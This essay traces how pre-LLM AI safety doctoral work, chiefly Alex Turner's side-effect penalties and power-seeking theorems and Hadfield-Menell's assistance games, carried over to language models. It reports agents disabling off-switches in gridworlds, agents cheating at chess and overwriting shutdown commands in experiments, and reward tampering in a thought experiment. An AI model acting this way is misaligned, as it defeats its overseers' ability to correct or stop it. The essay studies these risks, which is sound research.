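# How doctoral projects in AI safety fared when the field moved to large language models

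## Doctoral research in AI safety before and after language models

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including by pursuing goals their designers never intended. A small number of doctoral students chose topics in the field between about 2013 and 2020. Many expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers train a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, so they framed their research questions around RL. Some were still writing their dissertations when large language models (LLMs) came to dominate AI research. An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict large amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions or to act as an agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions.

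A doctoral project counts as pre-LLM if its author chose its central question and formal setting before June 2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, or continued a line of work from before then. Examples include Alex Turner's study of side effects and power-seeking at Oregon State University, Dylan Hadfield-Menell's work on assistance games at Berkeley, and Joar Skalse's theory of reward learning at Oxford. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave, both at Berkeley, worked on systems that fail under attack. Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, both at the Australian National University, worked on the mathematics of ideal agents.

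### Why a thesis topic is hard to change

A doctorate is a research degree that ends with a book-length thesis, which a committee of academics has to approve. In computer science, the thesis usually combines several papers. Guo (2012), in *The Ph.D. Grind*, a memoir of six years at Stanford, wrote that students there were expected to be lead author on two to four related papers, which took most of them four to eight years. People who earned a computer science doctorate in the United States in 2024 had spent a median of 5.7 years in their programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, in *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. British and Australian doctorates usually take three to four years.

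The papers in a thesis have to be related, which makes it hard for a student to change subject. Each one is also slow to produce. Guo described conferences that took about three months to review a submission, the top ones accepting 8 to 16 percent, so a paper could go through several rounds of rejection and revision over years. A student who changes subject in the fourth year keeps the published papers but may no longer be able to use them in a thesis.

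Money and personal obligation also tie students to their advisers. An adviser, the professor who supervises a student's research, typically also pays for it from grants, and Guo found it normal for new students to join a project that a grant already covered. (Unlike most students, Guo had fellowships for five of the six years.) Under Berkeley's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024), the adviser decides when the thesis is ready. Students there may change advisers, though the department warns that it can be awkward to leave someone who has put time and funding into them.

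On some accounts, a doctorate is less binding than it sounds. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argued that a doctorate more or less guarantees three to five years of support, that a student with a hands-off adviser can work on almost anything, and that this is long enough to try two or more ambitious agendas. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* adds that students are not locked in for six years and can leave, at some risk of upsetting the adviser. Both points seem right about the early years. Switching agendas or leaving helps less later on, because a second agenda needs time to produce its own papers and a student who leaves does not save the project.

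### Reinforcement learning in one small example

Researchers usually describe an RL problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definition, which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $p$, which say how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action;
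- a reward function $r(s,a,s')$, which assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, here between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule that determines which action the system takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

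A robot looks after one table. The table is either dirty or clean, and the robot can wipe, wait or spill. Wiping a dirty table makes it clean, spilling on a clean table makes it dirty, and every other choice leaves the table as it was. All the transition probabilities are therefore 0 or 1. (If the cloth missed the stain one time in five, wiping a dirty table would make it clean with probability 0.8.) The table starts dirty and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

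If the designer awards one point for every step that ends with a clean table, a policy of wiping when the table is dirty and waiting when it is clean earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. A policy of alternately wiping and spilling earns less, $1/(1-0.81)$ or about 5.3, because it gets a point only on every second step. If the designer instead awards a point each time a dirty table becomes clean, which sounds like nearly the same instruction, wiping and then waiting earns only one point. Wiping and spilling still earns about 5.3, so an RL algorithm that works perfectly will learn to do that.

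The second reward function is mathematically valid, but it is a mistake because it differs from what the designer wanted. Much early AI safety research was about such differences.

### From written rewards to learned ones

In reward learning, researchers infer the reward function from human behaviour, comparisons or other feedback instead of writing it by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) argued for this approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, tasks for which it is unclear how to write a suitable reward function. They warned that a simple function will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want, and they traced then-recent worries about misaligned AI to this difficulty. An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, recovers a reward function from demonstrations.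 It requires a human who can demonstrate the task, which is difficult if the robot has many joints and is not shaped like a person.

Their system ran three processes at once. A policy acted in a simulated environment and an RL algorithm adjusted it to increase a predicted reward. Human contractors watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to agree with their choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards summed over the two clips, the model puts the probability that a person prefers the first at

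$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise choices into scores. It works much like chess ratings. A clip whose predicted reward is one point higher than the other's should win about 73 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the figure to about 71 percent.

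The contractors needed three to five seconds for an average comparison. The system learned most of the tasks the researchers tried, in Atari games and simulated robotics, from fifteen minutes to five hours of human time, with feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had a reward function, from about an hour of human time. The comparisons had to continue during training because fresh feedback stopped the policy from exploiting flaws in the learned reward, as the spilling robot had exploited its reward formula.

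Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this method to language models, with people comparing two answers to the same question instead of two clips. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons, then train the main model to score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls RLHF the tool most associated with rapid progress in post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after the long first stage of training on mostly web text.

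### What researchers expected, and what arrived

The most impressive AI system of the mid-2010s was AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. RL had made it strong, and it had the explicit goal of winning the game. Safety researchers asked what would happen if a far more capable agent of this kind had a goal in the open world. Somebody would have to specify that goal, and the spilling robot suggests how that might go wrong. AlphaGo also had no language, so nobody could explain to it what they meant. The reward function therefore looked like the only way to give such an agent a goal, and even the admittedly naive plan of inferring human values from records of behaviour was a plan for producing a reward function.

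Language models removed that constraint. A user can tell an LLM what to do in ordinary words, and the model has learned much about what people usually mean by them before it is trained on any reward. The change took several years, and the table below compares its timeline with that of a doctorate begun in August 2017, using the timetable that Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department now publishes.

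| Date | Event | The student who began in August 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2017 | Google researchers introduce the transformer, the type of neural network behind later language models | About to start |
| October 2018 | Google releases BERT, a transformer that breaks records on many language tasks | Third semester |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | Fourth semester |
| June 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3, more than 100 times as large | Has just reached the six-semester deadline for the qualifying exam |
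| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Eleventh semester, the department's target for finishing |
| From September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 and its successors bring large-scale RL back | Graduated, probably more than a year ago |

A student who entered Berkeley's doctoral program in fall 2017 would have defended a research plan and then finished at about the time ChatGPT introduced the public to a different kind of AI. The qualifying exam, where students show a committee a promising line of research, would have been due by spring 2020, weeks before GPT-3. Many computer science students there take it later, by the end of the fourth year, and combine it with a formal thesis proposal. That would have put the decision in 2021, after GPT-3 but more than a year before ChatGPT. Berkeley EECS allows until the end of the tenth semester for a separate proposal, which here means May 2022.

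ChatGPT directly disrupted doctoral research in language processing, and students with dissertations under way "really had to pivot hard", as one doctoral student told Quanta Magazine. It did not solve the problems that AI safety students were studying, such as the harm a badly specified goal can cause. But researchers now wanted to see those problems studied in language models, and a result about small Markov decision processes did not obviously apply to a chatbot.

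The field then partly returned to RL. With o1, which OpenAI released in preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, developers began to rely heavily on RL to train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The models spent longer reasoning before they answered. As developers extended this approach to agents that use software tools over many steps, concern about reward-seeking behaviour returned. RLHF was already a form of RL, but its reward represented human approval of a response. In the newer training, the reward often depends on whether the model completed the task correctly, which is closer to AlphaGo's reward for winning. The older RL terms apply again fairly easily: the state is the text so far and any tool output, and an action is the next piece of text or the next command.

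### What can outlast a shift

A doctoral project includes a problem, a formal result, a method and the skills the researcher learned. Some of these could survive the move to large language models even if others did not, so whether a project survived is a separate question for each part.

A result or method is stranded if it is still correct but researchers hardly use it in current work on AI systems. Something has carried over if researchers use it in work on language models, whether it is a theorem, a problem or a skill. Revived work was stranded until researchers took it up again.

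The 2017 experiments on human preferences were not a doctoral project, but they show that some parts of a project can carry over to language models when others do not. The problem of training a system towards a goal that nobody can write down carried over unchanged. So did the formula for comparisons, which was already 65 years old when Christiano and colleagues applied it to simulated robots. The method carried over in outline, since developers kept the human choices and the fitted reward but did not need the video clips. Lambert describes newer techniques, called direct alignment algorithms, that change even this outline by training the language model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model.

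Formal results are the hardest of the four to judge. A theorem about MDPs stays true whatever the industry builds, so its relevance depends on whether its assumptions are close enough to a current system for anyone to rely on it. As systems change, a theorem that seemed irrelevant in 2023 might have seemed relevant in 2025.

Skills seem to carry over most easily. Lambert took a doctorate in robotics and was building an RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT came out. Gleave and colleagues argue that a doctorate mainly teaches students to generate research ideas and predict which will work, but concede that it does very little to teach them to judge whether a project, if it works, will matter for safety. A shift in the field tests that second kind of judgement most.

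The phrase "carried over" can also mislead. A problem may be widespread in current research because a thesis introduced it, or because researchers who never read the thesis encountered the same difficulty. Showing that an idea is used on language models is fairly easy, but crediting the thesis also requires a link through citations, shared authors or code, and sometimes there is none.

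## Side effects and power-seeking: Alex Turner's thesis at Oregon State

Alex Turner began a doctorate in computer science at Oregon State University in autumn 2016 and submitted his thesis in May 2022. The thesis is almost entirely about reinforcement learning agents in simulated worlds. By early 2023, he had moved from that work to altering the internal activations of language models.

Turner's safety research dates from 2018, when he interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley. He later recalled thinking that he would rather be expelled than miss the internship, and that this gave him the courage to look for an adviser who would let him work on AI safety, whatever happened to his funding. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) thanks his first adviser, Alan Fern, for support in a rocky first year. His second, Prasad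 Tadepalli, let him follow his own directions "even before their sense was apparent". Two charities, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, also supported him, so his topic depended less than usual on an adviser's grants.

### Penalising side effects

An agent rewarded only for its task has no reason to avoid disturbing anything else. In the thesis, Turner imagines an AI that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise that. Nobody can list every such accident in advance. Earlier proposals penalised change in the state of the world, or the loss of states that the agent could still reach. But an explosion in an empty desert changes the state of the world a great deal and interferes with almost nobody's plans. Turner instead proposed basing the penalty on what the agent could still achieve.

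Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, called the resulting method attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies the task reward $R$ and a set of $N$ auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal the agent learns a value $Q_i(s,a)$: the total discounted reward it could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. It compares this with the value of doing nothing, written $\varnothing$. In the form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used, the agent trains on

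$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a crate stands between the agent and its goal. Pushing it out of the way earns 1 point but wedges it permanently in a corner. The only auxiliary goal involves the crate, and its attainable value is 5 if the agent waits and 2 after the push. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty is $0.5 \times |2-5| = 1.5$, so the push is worth $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. Walking around the crate leaves the auxiliary value close to 5, so the agent keeps nearly all of its point, slightly discounted because it arrives later. It therefore takes the longer route, without anyone having to tell it that crates matter.

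(The 2019 version also divided the penalty by the total auxiliary value of doing nothing. The push would then cost only 0.3, and the agent would still go round if the delay cost it less than that.)

The method assumes that how well an agent can achieve one goal is correlated with how well it can achieve others. A wedged crate hinders many goals, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue some arbitrary goal will often protect its ability to pursue the right one.

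Two details of the penalty turned out to matter a lot. First, it counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent that expects shutdown from disabling its off-switch, because doing so would make it better able to pursue every auxiliary goal. Second, AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that same step. If it used the starting state instead, the agent would be penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it used the world in which the agent had never acted, the agent might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to be destroyed.

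Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, tiny levels in which an agent moves one square at a time. Each level gave a reward of 1 for the task and a hidden score of −2 for a particular side effect. They compared the method with other approaches, including relative reachability, an earlier method by Krakovna and others that penalises only the loss of reachable states.

| Level | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary RL | Relative reachability | AUP without a model | AUP with planning |
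|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Wedging a crate in a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing human | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a human | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

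The planning agent had a perfect model of its level and looked nine steps ahead. Without a model, AUP compared disabling the switch with waiting for one step. The agent could still disable the switch after waiting, so the penalty was far too small. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels too if it had the same two details. The table is therefore stronger evidence for those details than for using random goals. Better evidence for random goals is that five were enough, although the default was thirty.

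SafeLife, a test suite by Wainwright and Eckersley, has billions of states, compared with dozens in gridworlds. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules and a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for tasks such as removing red cells, but its reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) described AUP as a promising approach that needed more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments.

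Turner and colleagues made that attempt within months. Random goals over so many states would have taken far too long to learn, so they let an agent wander for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, on what it saw. The autoencoder reduced each view of the grid to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent about a million steps learning to raise this number, and then 3.9 million learning the task under the penalty.

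On the one task where new cells appeared at random, AUP earned 111 percent of the reward that the same algorithm earned without a penalty and caused 39 percent of the side effects. On an easier building task, it caused 27.8 percent of the side effects. AUP did less well on the other two tasks. With more green cells around, it still caused 63 percent of the side effects and earned less reward, and on the red-cell task it reduced side effects by only about a quarter. On both of those tasks, where little changed by itself, a crude penalty on any change to the grid protected green cells better than AUP did, but it reduced reward more. Where new cells kept appearing, the crude penalty usually left the agent with no reward.

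These are good results for a method that had no information about green cells. However, the main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on, and a random auxiliary goal without the autoencoder did well on only one of the four tasks. When the researchers raised the penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

### POWER and the 2021 theorem

In autumn 2019 Turner took up a second topic, instrumental convergence. This is the idea that an agent with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because an agent that is off cannot achieve anything. Several writers had argued for it informally, and critics had replied that it attributes human drives to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of it for MDPs. The finished paper appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning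 conference.

They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\times\underset{R}{\text{average}}\,\Big(V_R(s)-R(s)\Big).$$

The formula averages over reward functions $R$ drawn from some probability distribution, and $V_R(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward an agent can expect to collect from state $s$ under $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$, so its choices cannot change that reward. The fraction in front converts the discounted total into an average per step.

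Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that is switched off stays where it is and receives that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

The theorem concerns what is optimal for most reward functions, with "most" used in an unusual sense. For any reward function, it compares all the versions produced by shuffling which states get which rewards. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, and the two sets do not overlap with each other or with the remaining outcomes. Then, for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

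A small example shows why. An agent must choose between one final state, "off", and a region with three final states, and it stays permanently in whichever final state it reaches. The four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the best state is in the larger set three times in four. The argument also works without probabilities, because four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in only 6 of them.

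Models of RL tasks often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave, while an agent that stays on can reach many others. Under the theorem, most reward functions then make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If the rules of the game stay the same but the score function varies, most score functions still make it best to avoid the ghost, because a live player can reach thousands of outcomes that a dead one cannot.

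The result is not true by definition, because an option with less POWER can be optimal more often than one with more. An appendix gives the example of an agent at a fork. One road keeps three final states open and has a POWER of 3/4. The other leads more directly to two of the three and has a POWER of 2/3. If the agent prefers even slightly to avoid delay, the more direct road is optimal two times in three.

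### What the theorem leaves out

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent sees the whole state. They noted that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent sees only part of the state. They also conjectured that agents seeking POWER would gather resources at other agents' expense, but said they had no formal account of when this would happen.

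The theorem's way of counting is also a problem, because it gives every shuffled version of a reward function the same weight, and developers do not choose reward functions by shuffling. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but replies that it may still be hard to find a version that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorem does not address how hard it is to design such a function.

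Turner came to think there was a deeper mistake, and argued in a 2022 essay that reward is not the optimization target. In a common kind of RL, the algorithm adjusts the network so that the agent does more of what it did before a reward arrived. The reward determines how the network changes, but the finished network need not represent reward or aim at it.

If a designer gives a table-cleaning robot a point for every step with a clean table, training might produce a robot that wipes whenever it sees a stain. In the training room, this robot behaves exactly like one that pursues points. In a room with a lever that adds points directly, the robot that pursues points pulls the lever, while the stain-wiper may ignore it. A theorem about policies that are optimal for a reward function describes the robot that pursues points, but it is a poor guide to the stain-wiper once the room changes. Turner's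 argument is about what training guarantees, so it does not rule out that some trained systems will pursue reward.

The last research chapter of the same thesis addresses part of this. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$. Suppose every setting that leads to $A$ has $n$ rearrangements that lead to $B$, with no rearrangement counted twice. Then among all the rearrangements, at least $n$ times as many lead to $B$ as to $A$. In the example with one "off" state and three others, this gives the factor of three that the 2021 theorem did not.

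They call such a procedure retargetable. Examples include choosing the outcome with the highest reward, picking an outcome at random, and reading a number from one to six and picking $A$ only when the number is one. A procedure that always picks $A$ is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli applied the same test to a whole training process, with the reward function as the input and the trained policy's behaviour as the output. Their example was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. DQN, an RL algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, whichever items earn points, so changing the reward cannot redirect it to another room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough for such changes to work. They speculated that better algorithms are often better because people can direct them toward more outcomes. If so, progress in RL would strengthen the tendency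 to seek power.

This answers the objection about optimality and partly answers the one about reward, since a reward function can be an input to training without being the trained agent's goal. It does not answer the objection about counting, because "most settings" still means most rearrangements, and developers pick their settings on purpose. Applying the results to real systems also depends on the speculation that training a network on different rewards would give it different internal goals. Turner and Tadepalli wrote that their results do not prove that anyone will build AI that seeks power over the world.

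### Turner's own assessments

The thesis opens with two ways humanity might lose control of the future. In one, thousands of narrow machine learning systems compete for people's attention and money. In the other, progress is slow until researchers train large RL agents together on many tasks, and the agents learn goals of their own and collude. Neither involves a language model, although GPT-3 had been released nearly two years earlier. Turner estimated about a 70 percent chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

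Soon after finishing his doctorate, Turner published a retrospective on it that was mostly about mistakes. He wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures (penalties such as AUP) and power-seeking "way earlier than I did". He found these problems comfortable and clearly defined, and he enjoyed proving theorems whether or not they mattered for alignment, the problem of getting an AI to act on the goals its designers intend. In 2019 a fellow researcher had suggested that he map out the alignment problem from end to end. He put it off because he did not feel ready, but later decided that nobody ever feels ready. He called AUP pointless for aligning advanced AI, though he remained proud of it and of the theory.

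Other items on the list concerned his habits of mind. He had studied topology and analysis partly to catch up with researchers he admired, had worried too much about criticism, and had deferred to people with high status. One reader, who had also done a doctorate, disagreed, arguing that these are normal stages of becoming a researcher. A beginner who is confused by an expert's argument has usually misunderstood it, and building credibility early lets a person take risks later. That seems a fair defence of the habits, but it doesn't address his complaint about the choice of problem, which is the one relevant to how the project fared.

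In 2022, Turner said that he had become hopeful about a different approach to alignment and then noticed that he no longer had much hope for the older ones. He admitted that he had not found any specific objection to them through the new approach, and he did not give language models as a reason for his change of mind.

By October 2024, Turner's explanation included the change in AI. He had expected advanced AI to take longer and to come through robotics and deep RL, and the AI that arrived seemed much friendlier to him. The examples that had motivated AUP now seemed quaint. A robot that runs on a language model might break a vase because it misjudged a movement, but he found it hard to imagine one that knew its owner wanted a clean room and broke vases to finish sooner. AUP had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He wrote that it might one day help agents check with their users before taking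 drastic actions, or that users might simply ask agents to check.

The thesis contains an answer to this line of thought. Turner argued that an AI may know what people want and still not do it if its own objectives differ. So the vase example is out of date only if language models also act on what they understand. Whether they do is an empirical question, and their grasp of ordinary requests does not settle it.

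Turner was harder on the power-seeking papers. He did not say that the proofs were wrong, and he was still proud of the formal work and of the 281 theorems in the thesis. But the papers treated reward as the agent's goal, and he sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* so that it would stop potentially misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are relevant in practice to predicting what RL training produces.

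### The theorems and AUP in 2025 and 2026

Philosophers have since examined what the theorems support. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that they do not support the conclusion that matters, namely that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent can find power useful without going to extremes to get it, just as most people find money useful for most of their goals but few rob banks. Proving that agents tend to avoid shutdown also does not prove that they would try to take over. At most, it shows that an agent already intent on taking over would be hard to switch off.

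His most interesting objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem favours going there. A defender could accept this, but then the danger is easy to fix, because developers can just add a Dreamland. The defender could instead say that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, but then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

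In the four-state example, suppose the modeller splits "off" into five states that differ only in what the idle machine is counting. The best of the eight final states is now an "off" state five times in eight, so most reward functions favour shutdown, even though only the modeller's list of states has changed. This looks like a serious problem for any attempt to predict a real system's behaviour from the theorem, although the mathematics still holds.

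Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He names the 2021 paper as the closest precedent for his own argument, but objects that such theorems assume a lot about the agent's goals, in particular that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards over time. He instead uses decision trees in which the agent can have any preferences over final outcomes, and finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power unless one already knows something about its goals. The claim therefore yields few firm predictions for most systems, though he argues that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

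Researchers who study language models still cite the theorem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) relies on it and on a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar about learned goals instead of optimal policies. According to that result, an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* repeats Turner's caution about trained policies and leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a study of how readily LLM agents pursue instrumental behaviour, also cites the theorem.

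Experiments now address the question directly, and *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two of them. In one, AI agents playing chess against a strong program occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play. In the other, models that had to shut down partway through a set of maths problems sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. The results of such experiments do not depend on any proof about MDPs. The problem of power-seeking has carried over to language models, and the theorem gives researchers a reason to look for it, but they cannot use the theorem to predict what a particular system will do.

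AUP, by contrast, has been adapted for language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) use its penalty to supervise language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers. They criticize the original for requiring optimal values for every auxiliary goal, lacking a principled way to set $\lambda$, and giving no guarantee about how often bad outcomes occur. They credit AUP explicitly, so this is a revival of the method four years after Turner called it pointless for aligning advanced AI, though one paper does not make it a standard technique.

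### From a maze to language models

Turner had been hopeful in 2022 because of shard theory, an approach he developed with Quintin Pope. It starts from the same criticism of reward. If training does not make reward a network's goal, there is no reason to expect the network to have one fixed goal at all. According to shard theory, a trained network contains many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each of which becomes active in the kind of situation that formed it. A person, for instance, may care more about a friend in the room than about one far away. Turner at first gave the idea about a 5 percent chance of being a direct and fairly short path to solving alignment, which he decided was enough to stake some reputation on it.

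In late 2022 Turner moved to experiments because AI was changing quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect. He was also tired of arguing online, and Andrew Critch, a co-author of the 2021 paper, had persuaded him that it was not very productive. In October 2024 he still thought shard theory was broadly right, but wished he had stated its claims more precisely and called it a frame instead of a theory.

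Turner and his collaborators first studied a small network that another group had trained with RL to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They expected the network to have several goals that depended on context, and reported that it did. They also found ways to change the mouse's behaviour without retraining the network. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference between the two lists. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations while the network was running, the mouse largely ignored the cheese.

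After seeing the technique work on only a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60 percent chance that it would be a big deal for language models. His team then tried it on GPT-2-XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model. They ran the model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the activations partway through the network. They then added the difference between the two sets of activations while the model responded to another prompt, which shifted its text towards the first prompt of the pair. This difference, called a steering vector, requires only one pair of prompts and no further training. In later tests on models including Llama 3, the team reported the best results to date at making negative text positive and at reducing toxic language, with little loss of other abilities. Dozens of follow-up papers appeared in 2023 and 2024. At Google DeepMind, which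 Turner had joined by November 2023, he and a colleague tried to steer the Gemini models towards higher benchmark scores and failed.

Steering vectors carried over from an RL agent to language models within months, but they are not a result of the thesis. It is less clear what the doctorate contributed to them. Turner's SafeLife experiments had trained RL agents with neural networks, so a maze-solving network must have been familiar to him. The theorems seem to have contributed nothing directly. Gleave and colleagues think a doctorate teaches people to predict which ideas will work. The 60 percent bet fits that view fairly well, though a single successful forecast is weak evidence.

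The clearest link is Turner's rejection of an assumption in his thesis, that reward is an agent's goal. This gave him a reason to look inside a network for whatever was guiding it, and that search led to the cheese vector. His later work at Google DeepMind also compares activations on two versions of an input. In a 2025 project on Gemini and other models, he and his colleagues added an irrelevant cue to prompts, such as a sign of the user's bias or the wrapper text of a jailbreak, and trained the model to match its activations on the plain prompts.

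## Assistance games at Berkeley: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Lawrence Chan and a later revival

Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote his doctoral thesis at Berkeley on assistance games, which are mathematical models of a machine that helps a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. In 2017 he suggested to an intern, Lawrence Chan, a harder case in which the person doesn't know either. Both worked on very small decision problems and had robots in mind. When developers began to teach language models human preferences, they used RLHF, which is cruder and much easier to apply, and assistance games remained a minor topic until about 2025.

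### Inferring goals from behaviour

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm infers someone's goals from their behaviour by searching for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell, later one of Hadfield-Menell's advisers, described the IRL problem in 1998.

The first IRL methods assumed that people behave optimally, which they don't. Later methods usually assume that a person chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking it. With two options, this is the formula Christiano and colleagues fitted to human comparisons.

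In the mid-2010s, some safety researchers imagined running IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function that represents human values. They would then use RL to train an AI on that reward function. They knew this was naive, partly because many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Joar Skalse later worked on this problem at Oxford.

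Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two other problems with IRL. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they value coffee, but the robot should not want coffee itself. Giving the robot the permanent aim of serving the person's reward fixes this easily. The second problem is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person just does the task while the robot watches, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare supplies are and let the learner make a few bad cups, and IRL doesn't allow for any of this.

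### One reward, which only the human knows

Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is the basic form of an assistance game. It is an MDP with two players, a human $H$ and a robot $R$, who both act and both receive the reward

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

The parameter $\theta$ represents what the human wants. At the start of the game, $\theta$ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. The robot can learn about $\theta$ only by watching what the human does. Teaching by the human and learning by the robot don't have to be programmed in, because both raise the reward the two players share.

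Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues illustrated this with a small factory. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that staples matter more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less, a robot that interprets the choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. The best human policy therefore differs from the one IRL assumes.

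They also ran simulations in which a robot used IRL to learn where the rewards were on a grid. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a demonstrator trying to teach also visited the other good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. The human demonstrators were algorithms, so the simulations tested the mathematics rather than how people teach.

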